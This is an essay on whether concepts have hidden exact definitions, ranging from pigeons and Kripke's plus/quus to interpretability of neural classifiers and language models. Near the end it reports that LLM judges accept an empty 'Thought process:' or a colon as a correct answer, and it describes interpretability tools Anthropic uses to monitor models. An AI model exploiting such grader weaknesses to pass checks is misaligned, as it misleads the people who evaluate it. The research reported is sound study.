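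Brooks and Hannah (2006), in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, point out that the rules people give one another in everyday life and in expert work are usually too vague to decide cases, and argue that these rules mainly help a learner know what to look at. In their experiments, people relied more on familiar-looking features than on unfamiliar-looking ones that satisfied the rule equally well. This fits the chick-sexing sheet, which described where to find the bead and then showed novices what a round one looks like.

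### Pigeons and breast cancer

Animals can learn to sort things without verbal instructions. In 2015 Richard Levenson and colleagues trained pigeons to sort microscope images of human breast tissue into benign and malignant. The birds pecked one of two buttons and got food when they were right. Within about two weeks their accuracy rose from 50 per cent to around 85 per cent, and they did nearly as well with images they had never seen. When the researchers combined four birds' answers, accuracy reached 99 per cent.

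The pigeons could not state a definition of cancer, and no pathologist had taught them one. They might have found a visual rule, perhaps about how densely the cells were packed, or they might equally have compared each image with ones they remembered, since pigeons have excellent visual memories. In 1984 William Vaughan and Sharon Greene reported that pigeons could learn which of more than 300 photographs would bring food, even though the experimenters had divided the photographs at random, so there was no rule to find.

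In 2011 J. David Smith and colleagues gave pigeons rule-based and information-integration tasks like Ashby's. People learn the rule-based kind much faster, but the pigeons learned both at about the same speed. Supporters of the two-system theory take this to mean that pigeons have only the procedural system. The result at least suggests that the pigeons got no special benefit from a rule that people find easy to state.

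Levenson's pigeons also learned to recognise the tiny calcium deposits in mammograms that can be a sign of cancer, and again they succeeded with new images. But when the task was to tell harmless masses from malignant ones, which is difficult even for radiologists, they learned the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised the pictures, so their training results alone would have wrongly suggested that they could tell the two kinds of mass apart.

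## Does a complete description of the brain count as a definition?

Whether a pigeon has memorised its pictures or found a rule, something in its brain makes it peck one button and not the other. The same is true of a person who says "tiger". This suggests an argument for exact definitions that doesn't depend on any theory of how people sort things:

1. The brain is a physical mechanism, so its state and the signals reaching it determine what the person says about each case.
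2. A complete description of the mechanism would therefore yield the person's verdict on every case.
3. A finite rule that settles every case without further judgement is an exact definition.
4. The mechanism is in the person's head, so the person has an exact definition in mind.

This argument from mechanism is partly right. Philosophers' failure to define knowledge is no reason to doubt that people's judgements about it have an exact physical cause. The mechanism also works without an inner reader to understand it.

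A person's head contains the mechanism that classifies things, not a description of that mechanism. A complete description of the brain would fit the person's behaviour, much as a rule about diameters fits a coin-sorting machine, but the neurons cause the behaviour. The description would also predict only what the person would call a tiger, whereas a definition is supposed to determine which things are tigers.

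### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed an argument that people can't be machines because nobody could write rules for what to do in every situation. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a fault could make both lights come on together. Turing agreed that a complete set of such rules seems impossible, but thought the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which people can be conscious of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People could lack complete rules of conduct and still obey complete laws of behaviour.

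Anyone who relies on the argument from mechanism makes the same mistake in reverse, by starting from laws of behaviour and concluding that people have something like a rule of conduct. The classical definition of a square is a rule of conduct, because a person can check a figure against it, whereas a complete description of the brain is a law of behaviour. A tacit definition would have to cause judgements, as a law does, and also contain conditions about stripes or ancestry, as a rule does. The fact that brains obey laws doesn't show that they contain such a definition.

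Turing also argued that failing to find a law does little to show that none exists. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the machine replied with another within two seconds, and Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Trying every number would take about 600 million years. So a machine can follow a short, exact rule that observers will never work out from its answers.

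Turing's program gives some support to the idea of hidden definitions, but people are much more predictable than the program. Anyone who knows English can predict almost every time what a stranger will call a tiger. An approximate rule for tigers is easy to find, but nobody can state an exact one. We would expect this if people sort things by similarity, although a very complicated definition could produce the same behavior.

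### Planets don't solve equations

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared people to planets, which move as certain differential equations describe but aren't solving the equations. Dreyfus accepted that the nervous system presumably obeys physics, and that a computer could in principle simulate it. But the simulation would work with information about the physical and chemical properties of the brain, whereas the person was dealing with information about an animal. The equations might not mention stripes at all. (Dreyfus also argued that computers following rules could not match human understanding. That prediction has aged badly, but the point about planets doesn't depend on it.)

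A defender can reply that brains are not much like planets. No part of a planet stands for its distance from the sun, while the visual system has cells that respond to edges, and other cells that use those responses. So the brain may be doing something much closer to calculating than orbiting. This reply is fair, but it relies on how the brain is organised, not just on its being physical, so the defender needs evidence about that organisation of the kind Evans and Davies described.

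In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the computer scientist Papert (1968) had already answered Dreyfus's earlier claim that people's use of words like "game" cannot be formalised. He imagined a sealed computer sorting cubes into two stacks. Observers without a copy of its program could easily describe roughly what it was doing, but they might never find the exact description, and one of them might even claim that no program could simulate a computer.

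However, Papert admitted that even the program isn't quite what people want when they ask for the computer's criterion. Its lines look like "MOVEM FOO BAR", not "if six edges are seen". Similarly, someone who asks what makes an activity a game wants to hear about players and prizes, not neurons. This is a good defence of the view that human sorting may be as mechanical as a computer's, but Papert also conceded that a complete description of the mechanism may not be the definition anyone was asking for.

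### What people do with definitions

Someone could still call the description a definition, since it is finite and exact. One way to judge this is to ask whether people could use the description in the ways they want to use definitions.

It would be very hard to state. Turing mentioned estimates of the brain's storage capacity between 10 billion and a million billion binary digits, and he gave the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* a capacity of 2 billion. The description would therefore fill between five and half a million encyclopaedias. Most of it would have nothing to do with tigers, but nobody knows which parts to leave out. (For an artificial neural network, engineers do have a complete description, because they can print out its weights, the numbers that determine its outputs.)

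The description wouldn't help much with teaching either. Parents teach children the word "tiger" without knowing anything about neurons, and Turing expected the teachers of learning machines to be similarly ignorant of what was going on inside their pupils. A child with a complete description of her mother's brain could, given enough time, calculate what her mother would call a tiger, but the child still couldn't recognise one at the zoo.

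People also use definitions to justify what they say. A zoologist who says that a liger is not a tiger, because its father was a lion, gives a reason that other people can assess. A record of her neurons would explain why she gave that answer but would not justify it, since a record of this kind would explain a wrong answer equally well.

The question matters most when people make mistakes. Suppose a visitor to a safari park sees a large striped dog at dusk and says "tiger". A complete description of the visitor's brain would predict this answer. If that description were also the definition of "tiger", the answer would be correct, and so would every other answer the visitor gave about whether something is a tiger.

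Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine do something its designers didn't intend, from errors of conclusion, in which it produces a false statement. The visitor's brain may have no fault. To say the visitor has made an error of conclusion, we need to know what a tiger is, and we can't find that out just by predicting what the visitor will say.

### Noise, context and learning

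The argument also assumes that a person has one verdict on each case. Turing accepted that the nervous system does not jump between clearly separate states, because a small difference in the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the one leaving it. But he thought a digital computer could imitate such a system by giving the right sort of answer. To imitate an imprecise machine calculating π, for example, it could answer 3.14 with probability 0.55, 3.15 with probability 0.19, and so on.

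A description of the brain could deal with bookends in the same way, by giving the probability that a person will call them furniture. But a probability of 0.6 doesn't put bookends inside or outside the extension of "furniture". We could count everything above 0.5 as furniture, but then we would be supplying part of the definition ourselves.

A defender might say that a description of every molecule would remove most of this uncertainty. Perhaps it would, but the case would no longer be simply "bookends". It would be bookends as they appear to a particular person who has just been thinking about shelves:

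verdict = f(thing, context, state of the brain)

Even if f is exact, the set of things it counts as furniture changes with the context and the state of the brain. In Hampton's study, more people agreed that a lift is a vehicle when the question mentioned machines. A complete description of their brains would predict this without showing which answer was right.

People also change their minds as they learn. A commenter on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Extensions and Intensions* (2008) recalled a woman from Korea who had spoken English for some time and correctly called blood and stop signs red, but was very surprised to discover that pennies aren't red. A description of her brain from the day before would have included pennies in the extension of "red", but one from the day after would not.

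Turing considered a similar puzzle about how a learning machine's rules of operation can change if they should already cover everything that could happen to it. He answered that only less ambitious rules change, "claiming only an ephemeral validity", and compared them with the United States Constitution. The woman's brain may likewise have followed the same basic laws all along, but those laws would describe how she learns any word, and they would have been the same if she had never heard of red.

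### Plus and quus

If we could fix the context and remove the noise, the description would give all of a person's dispositions, meaning what they would say about each case if asked. Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that even these don't settle which rule the person is following. He was questioning an everyday picture, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in which people grasp a rule for each word and the rule determines how they ought to use it in future.

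The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Kripke's example. Suppose that Jones has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if both numbers are below 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have said 5. All her earlier answers fit both functions, so the sceptic can ask what fact about her makes this absurd suggestion false. An obvious reply is that she was always disposed to say 125, and that a complete description of her brain would have shown this.

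Kripke answered that people's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them. If quus differs from plus only for numbers like that, nothing she is disposed to say can distinguish the two functions. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions determined what she meant, she would mean a different function, for which 28 is the right answer. Kripke's more general objection was that what people mean by a word affects what they should say, and a disposition concerns only what they will say.

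Both problems arise with tigers. Most people have no settled disposition to say anything about a striped cat from another planet, so a complete description of their brains might predict only that they wouldn't know what to call it. And a complete description of the brain of the visitor who mistook the dog for a tiger would predict that mistake, just as a description of the brain of someone who forgets to carry would predict the wrong sum.

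Simon Blackburn replied to the first problem by comparing Jones to a glass. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if somebody strikes it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, Jones might be disposed to add numbers that she will never live to read. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without becoming a different kind of thing, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the potential to be world champion.

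To deal with mistakes, Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that we count only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when people are sober, rested and clear-headed. This would exclude many slips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that normal conditions would have to guarantee that Jones means the sum, and that such conditions are hard to describe without mentioning what she means. The tiger example raises a simpler problem, since a sober, well-rested visitor in perfect light might still call a well-made robot a tiger.

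David Lewis suggested that what a person means depends partly on which properties are natural. On his view, adding is more natural than quadding, so a person whose answers fit both is adding. Boghossian doubts that a single notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. But even if Lewis is right, we couldn't discover what a person means by studying only their brain, because we would also need to know which properties are natural.

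*Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) describes a similar argument about machines that Kripke made in a 1984 lecture. Any real calculator has a limited memory and eventually breaks down, so it might be multiplying, or it might be "nultiplying", which gives the product for numbers below some huge N and zero for the rest. We can't settle which by saying that the calculator would always give the product if it didn't malfunction, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics doesn't cover what objects are supposed to do. A calculator that gives zero for huge numbers is malfunctioning only if it is meant to multiply rather than nultiply.

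We can ask the calculator's designers which they intended. But if a similar object fell from the sky, a complete account of its physics wouldn't answer the question. The brain is in the same position, since no human being designed it. Burgess denies that natural selection gives organs a purpose. Other philosophers disagree, but even if selection gave our brains the purpose of spotting tigers, it is hard to see how it could have determined what to call a liger.

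*Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual theory of physical computation avoids this problem without circular reasoning. If that is right, we might be able to work out from a complete description exactly which function a person's brain computes. But we would still have to ask whether this function classifies tigers correctly, because the person's mistakes are also part of what the brain computes.

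Kripke's problem doesn't show that people mean nothing by their words, a conclusion he called "insane and intolerable". Some philosophers think that facts about meaning are real but can't be explained in other terms. On their view, "tiger" could have a meaning that a physical description of the brain would leave out.

### How long is a rule?

A complete description of the brain would be enormously long, but the length of a rule depends partly on the language in which we write it. "At least 10 of these 20 features" is a short rule in English. Now suppose that we can't mention numbers and must instead list the combinations of features that are sufficient. We would need an entry for every set of ten features, because something with exactly those ten and no others qualifies by that combination alone. The number of entries is:

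20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

Listing every possible case that qualifies, with all its features, would take 616,666 entries. So someone looking for a list of conditions could easily give up on a category that has a short rule of another kind.

For most possible categories, though, no choice of language would help. Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) begins with the example of days that are good for tennis. A day may be sunny, cloudy or rainy; warm or cold; normal or humid; and windy or calm, which makes 24 kinds of day. Any set of these is a possible category, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, categories. Only 108 of them have a rule that either specifies or ignores each feature, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind".

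With 40 yes-or-no features, there are 2^40 possible cases, about 1.1 trillion, and 2^(2^40) possible categories. We can show that almost none of these has a short rule. Suppose that we write each rule as a string of 0s and 1s. There are fewer than 2^m strings with fewer than m digits, so these can describe fewer than 2^m categories. A complete list, with a 1 or a 0 for each case, has 2^40 digits. The proportion of categories with a rule more than ten digits shorter than this is therefore less than:

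2^(2^40 − 10) / 2^(2^40) = 1/1024

For nearly all the others, the shortest rule is about as long as the list, which would take up 137 gigabytes.

People could never learn a category like that from examples. If a learner thought every possible category was equally likely, seeing a million tigers would not help it classify the next animal, because half the categories that fit everything so far would include that animal and half would not. Children learn the word from a handful of tigers, so they must expect categories to be fairly regular. The brain also could not store the whole list. By the lowest estimate of its capacity that Turing mentioned, it would have room for less than a hundredth of it.

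So the brain's method of recognising tigers must be far more compact than a list of every possible case. This slightly supports the view that concepts have hidden definitions, but a rule could be much shorter than 137 gigabytes and still take years to read aloud. The method also needn't be a list of conditions, since an exemplar model would be compact too.

### Treasure maps

Yudkowsky identifies the concept "tiger" with a pattern of neurons that detects whether signals from the visual cortex come from a tiger. In *Extensions and Intensions* he says that this pattern is too large to put into words, so a spoken definition can only help a listener find or build a similar concept. He calls definitions "treasure maps, not treasure". If we just point at a tiger, the listener may think the word means "yellow thing", and if we just say "dangerous yellow-black striped animal", the listener may imagine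 giant hornets. Pointing and describing together usually work.

This seems a good account of how people use most everyday definitions. A dictionary can define a tiger by its stripes, even though some tigers have none, because readers already divide up animals much as the writer does and need only a hint about which kind the word means. One commenter objected that a real definition should let anyone sort every possible thing exactly as the speaker does. By that standard, dictionaries define hardly any everyday words, and Yudkowsky could reasonably agree.

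However, the size of a mechanism is a poor reason to think that words can't capture what it does. A description of every atom in a pocket calculator would be far too long to read, but we can say in a few words that the calculator does arithmetic. The neurons that recognise tigers might follow a short rule too. The many failed attempts to state such a rule are much better evidence that none exists than the number of neurons is.

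Yudkowsky also takes the extension of his concept to be everything he calls a tiger, which would include any dog he mistook for one. If his neurons can misidentify tigers, they are his means of recognising tigers, and something else must help to determine what a tiger is. He makes an exception for mathematics, where the definition itself can be what we are looking for. For example, anyone can use the definition of "odd number" to correct a mistaken first impression about whether 447 is odd.

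## What does a trained classifier have in place of a definition?

An artificial neural network's weights give us a complete description of it, which we don't have for a brain. Many of these networks classify things about as reliably as people do, and researchers can inspect them, switch off parts and see how the answers change. So we can look for the definition directly in at least some classifiers.

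### Learning from labelled examples

A neural network is a very large formula built from simple parts called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, the neuron outputs this total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first neurons receive the data to be classified, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Later neurons receive the outputs of earlier ones, and the last ones produce a score for each category.

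A single neuron is much like Hampton's weighted sum, which cannot tell matching socks from odd ones. Two neurons and a final sum can. Let x₁ be 1 if the left sock is black and 0 if it is white, and let x₂ be the same for the right sock:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

score = 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂

If the socks match, both neurons give 0 and the score is 1. If they don't, one neuron gives 1 and the score is −1.

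It is easy to choose these weights by hand, but nobody knows how to choose weights by hand for recognising tigers. Engineers start with random weights and a large collection of photographs that people have labelled. At first the network's answers are no better than guesses. A formula called the loss, L, measures how far each answer is from the label. Calculus then gives the rate at which the loss would rise if a particular weight, w, rose slightly, and the training program moves the weight a little in the other direction:

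w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the size of the step. If the rate is 0.4 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.04. The program repeatedly adjusts all the weights in this way until most of its answers match the labels. Nobody supplies a definition at any stage, and the labels record which photographs show tigers but not why.

Once training ends, the weights determine how the network classifies every possible photograph, including photographs of things that don't exist yet. They are therefore an exact definition in the broad sense, and they guide the network's behaviour as well as fitting it. But ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million weights, and none is labelled "stripes". As with the argument from mechanism, the definition also covers only what the network classifies as a tiger, including its mistakes.

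### A tree with too many branches

We can rewrite the sock network as a series of yes-or-no questions, which computer scientists call a decision tree. Is x₁ − x₂ greater than zero? If so, the socks don't match. If not, is x₂ − x₁ greater than zero? If so, they don't match, and otherwise they do. This looks much more like a definition than a page of weights does.

In *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, Aytekin (2022) showed that the same conversion works for neural networks in general. A neuron of the common kind is either on, passing its total along, or off, passing zero. Once we know which neurons are on, the rest of the network is only multiplication and addition, so its output is one weighted sum of the original inputs. The tree can therefore check the neurons one at a time, end each path with a sum, and give exactly the same answers as the network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023)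 gives a formal proof for networks made of these on-off neurons. For networks whose neurons respond in a smooth curve, Aytekin's tree needs infinitely many branches.

Even the finite trees can be enormous. Each neuron can double the number of paths, so a network with d neurons before its final layer has a tree with up to 2^d endings. A first layer of 64 neurons can by itself produce 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion.

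Many of these paths are impossible. In the sock network, the two neurons can never both be on, so the tree has three endings instead of four. Aytekin trained a tiny network to calculate x² from x, and its tree shrank from 16 endings to 5 when questions already settled by earlier answers were removed. The smaller tree showed that the network approximated the curve with five straight lines and that this approximation lacked the curve's symmetry. It also showed how the network would behave outside its training range of −2.5 to 2.5. For every x above 1 the network calculates 3.47x − 2.83, so for x = 10 it gives about 32 instead of 100.

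*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for larger networks that builds only the branches that some training example reaches. Its running time grows a little faster than the number of neurons, whereas an earlier method's grew roughly as the nineteenth power of that number. The resulting trees reproduce the network's outputs up to rounding error, though networks for images may still be too large to convert. However, a new case can need a branch that was never built because no training example reached it, and people most want a definition's help with new cases.

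Monke and colleagues also warn that the trees may be too complex to understand, because each question involves many features at once. For photographs, a typical question would be whether 0.02 times the brightness of the first dot, minus 0.13 times that of the second, and so on for thousands of dots, is more than zero. Nobody could work out from even a short tree of such questions what makes the network classify a photograph as one of a tiger. It is therefore easier to put the network's rule into the form of a definition than to find terms that make the definition short.

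### Addition on a clock

Researchers did find the terms for one small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 plus 5 is 2. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so the network had to put each pair of numbers into one of 113 categories.

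They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The network had learned to add by turning. Imagine a wheel that turns by 14/113 of a full circle for every unit of the number. To add a and b, turn the wheel for a and then for b. The network represents each position by a cosine and a sine, and combines the two turns using formulas that many people learn at school:

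cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Here w is the angle the wheel turns for each unit. To test a candidate answer c, the network in effect turns the wheel back by c and measures how close it is to where it started. It does this with five wheels of different speeds and adds up the results:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

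For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which is 37 on this clock. If the wheels count equally, c = 37 scores 5, because each of the five wheels returns to its starting point and contributes 1. The score for c = 38 is about −2, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6. One wheel would not be enough to separate right from wrong answers this clearly. With only the first wheel, 37 would score 1 and 45 would score 0.998, because 45 is eight steps from 37, and eight steps of 14/113 of a circle make almost exactly one full turn.

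Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network worked like this. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five speeds from its calculations, but performance improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. The formula also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

This is probably the clearest example of a hidden rule that a classifier follows and cannot state. The rule is short, it causes the answers, and the researchers could read it. But the network does not add the numbers and subtract 113 when the total is 113 or more, which is the rule an observer would have guessed from its perfect answers.

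Accuracy was also a poor guide to what was happening during training. The wheels began to form while the network was still doing badly on new pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs improved suddenly later, when the part of training that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers. So for a long time the network contained both a list of cases and most of a general rule, and its perfect score on the training pairs was compatible with either.

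Later researchers found that networks trained with different settings learn different circuits for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some simple networks use every available speed, which is about half the number of hours on the clock, while others use far fewer. It proposes that they all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. Whether networks that give the same answers follow the same rule, as Quine wondered about speakers, seems to depend on how abstractly we describe the rule.

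The trigonometric method also appears in a different kind of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that does modular addition with pictures instead of symbols.

### A bag of heuristics

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its training text includes a good deal of arithmetic, mixed in with other writing. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four such models complete prompts like "226 − 68 =".

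To locate the parts involved, they ran the model on one problem while replacing the output of a single part with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to produce the right answers. They then examined what made each neuron respond. One was active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. None of these neurons raises the score of 158 alone, but 158 fits more of the patterns than other numbers do, so the small increases add up to give it the highest score.

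Nikankin and colleagues used an automatic procedure to match 91 per cent of the important neurons to simple patterns of this kind. They called the result a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems with that pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. The other neurons presumably made up for some of the loss. When they switched off the neurons for all the patterns in a problem, the model usually failed.

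The problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer less total support on the problems it got wrong. The researchers had expected the mistakes to occur on problems that too few heuristics covered. The heuristics appeared early in training and accumulated gradually, with no sign of a neat algorithm taking over later, as one did in Nanda's network.

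A model like this resembles the doorkeeper with the long list, except that people already know the short rule it has not learned. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the patterns because people can recognise them, and they accept that this may have affected their findings. They also point out that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit. A model that processes one digit at a time might learn something more like the method taught in schools.

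In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described three similar models differently. They found that the models arrange numbers along a helix that repeats with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 responds at every tenth number and so can be described either as a heuristic or as part of a pattern with period 10. In the same year, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. Here too, the model seems to combine partial clues that are reliable together.

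All these models answered in one step. More recent models usually work through hard problems in writing, and part of the computation then takes place in the written steps.

### Perfect scores for the wrong category

Researchers can tell whether a network has only memorised its training cases by testing it on new ones. It is harder to detect that a network has learned a general rule for a category other than the intended one.

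In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays of patients with and without the disease had often come from different hospitals. The networks relied partly on features such as the text printed at the edge of the image, which computer scientists call shortcuts. They did much worse on X-rays from hospitals that were not in their training data.

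The X-ray networks are a real case of Kripke's "quus" problem. Their answers in training fitted both "has COVID-19" and something closer to "comes from this hospital", and only testing them at a new hospital could distinguish the two. The networks had learned the second rule, which was exact but did not identify the disease.

Researchers can also misidentify a shortcut. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People said "cat", but the networks said "elephant", and many researchers concluded that image networks go by texture where people go by shape. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison by removing one kind of information at a time, instead of setting shape against texture. They found that the networks depended mostly on the shapes of small parts. More modern networks depended on these less, and networks trained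 on medical images relied more on colour. The 2019 experiment had revealed a real difference between networks and people, but the difference wasn't simply that networks use texture and people use shape.

Language models used as classifiers rely on shortcuts. Developers often use one model to judge whether another model's answer is correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that several leading models often accepted an "answer" that was only a colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Correct answers in the training examples had presumably often begun that way. On ordinary answers, the same models' judgments closely matched people's.

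Adversarial examples are cases that someone has deliberately altered to change a classifier's output. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a famous one in 2014. A network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but after they changed every pixel by an amount too small for people to see, it labelled the photograph as a gibbon with over 99 per cent confidence. They found the change with the same calculus used in training, but adjusted the picture to increase the loss instead of adjusting the weights to reduce it.

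A network can misclassify an altered photograph because it uses real evidence that people can't see and wouldn't accept as a reason. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this in 2019. They altered photographs so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a second network on these photographs alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, where it did far better than chance. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also go with cats in ordinary photographs.

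Engineers can train networks to resist such alterations, with partial success. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 per cent accuracy on a standard test with small pictures in ten categories, when an attacker could slightly change every picture. They estimated that even much larger networks would level off at about 90 per cent. After showing people some of the altered pictures, they estimated a similar limit for people, because some pictures no longer looked like what they had originally shown, so the original label was not clearly right. In a 2023 experiment, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues gave people two altered versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat more often than chance, even when neither picture looked anything like a cat. So people are slightly sensitive to these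 patterns too, although an alteration can completely change a network's classification of a picture that no person would hesitate over.

### Are some birds better than others for a network?

A network's output is a score, so its categories always have something like degrees of membership. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues found that the scores image networks gave to photographs partly predicted people's judgments of how typical the objects in them were.

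The evidence from language models is more mixed. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, compared many models with human ratings, including those from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. When the researchers grouped words with similar lists, the groups matched human categories well above chance. But the similarity between a word's list and the list for its category name was only weakly related to how typical people rated the item. For example, "robin" was not reliably closer to "bird" than "penguin" was.

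Shani and colleagues suggest that people and models make different trade-offs between compression and meaning. For example, someone told that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which saves space but loses details that might matter later. By their measure, the models compress more efficiently than people do and keep fewer fine distinctions. They add that the measure doesn't capture every aspect of human concepts.

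It also matters that Rosch's students were answering a question, whereas the distance between two lists of numbers is a measurement. Tom Heyman and Geert Heyman (2023) gave ChatGPT the same sort of rating task that people get. Its ratings resembled those of human participants, and were about as consistent from one occasion to the next as those of people tested a day apart. Perhaps the model was repeating what people have written about typical birds, including some of the psychologists' own results. Either way, the model contained information about typicality, even if the simplest way of measuring distance did not find it.

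As with Armstrong and colleagues' odd numbers, graded scores don't rule out an exact definition. The students' reversals about bookends were better evidence against one, but a network with fixed weights produces the same scores for the same input, unless its designers have added some randomness. It has an exact boundary, though the boundary may be somewhere no person would have put it.

### How much can researchers read today?

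Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks. One long-standing obstacle is that many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network, responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. If "tiger" were spread over neurons that also responded to unrelated things, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could read out a rule for tigers.

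Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that this problem has been exaggerated. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the essay as a working hypothesis. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of the neurons' responses had one main job, and only 2 to 4 per cent made no sense to the researchers. A similar project at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret fewer than 2 per cent of neurons. Cammarata warns that the exact figures depend on what counts as a single job.

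One neuron in a network began by responding to the letters "iy", came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. Each step makes sense, but no single feature is common to everything either neuron responds to. Wittgenstein described a similar pattern, which he called family resemblance. If networks are mostly made of parts like these, researchers may come to understand every part without finding a list of necessary and sufficient conditions.

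Replying on the forum LessWrong in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes these results but points out that one original purpose of the research was to anticipate what models will do in unexpected situations. A description of how a neuron responds to familiar text might not cover such situations, just as Monke's trees have no branch for a case unlike any in the training data.

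Researchers can also find rules that aren't there. In 2009 some neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and got a statistically significant response because they had deliberately left out a standard correction for making many comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks whose weights are still random and which have therefore learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against specific alternatives. The work on arithmetic meets this standard fairly well, since both Nanda and Nikankin predicted what would happen when they removed particular parts, and Nikankin compared the result with removing others.

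The largest interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. Anthropic's team spent years trying to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), whose first author, Neel Nanda, had led the work on modular addition.

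According to Lindsey, translating a model's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, although they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that lists the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another, which produces whole sentences using two extra copies of the model. One copy receives the numbers from a single moment of the original model's activity and writes a description of them. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. When a model was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description showed that the model had already planned to end on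 "rabbit".

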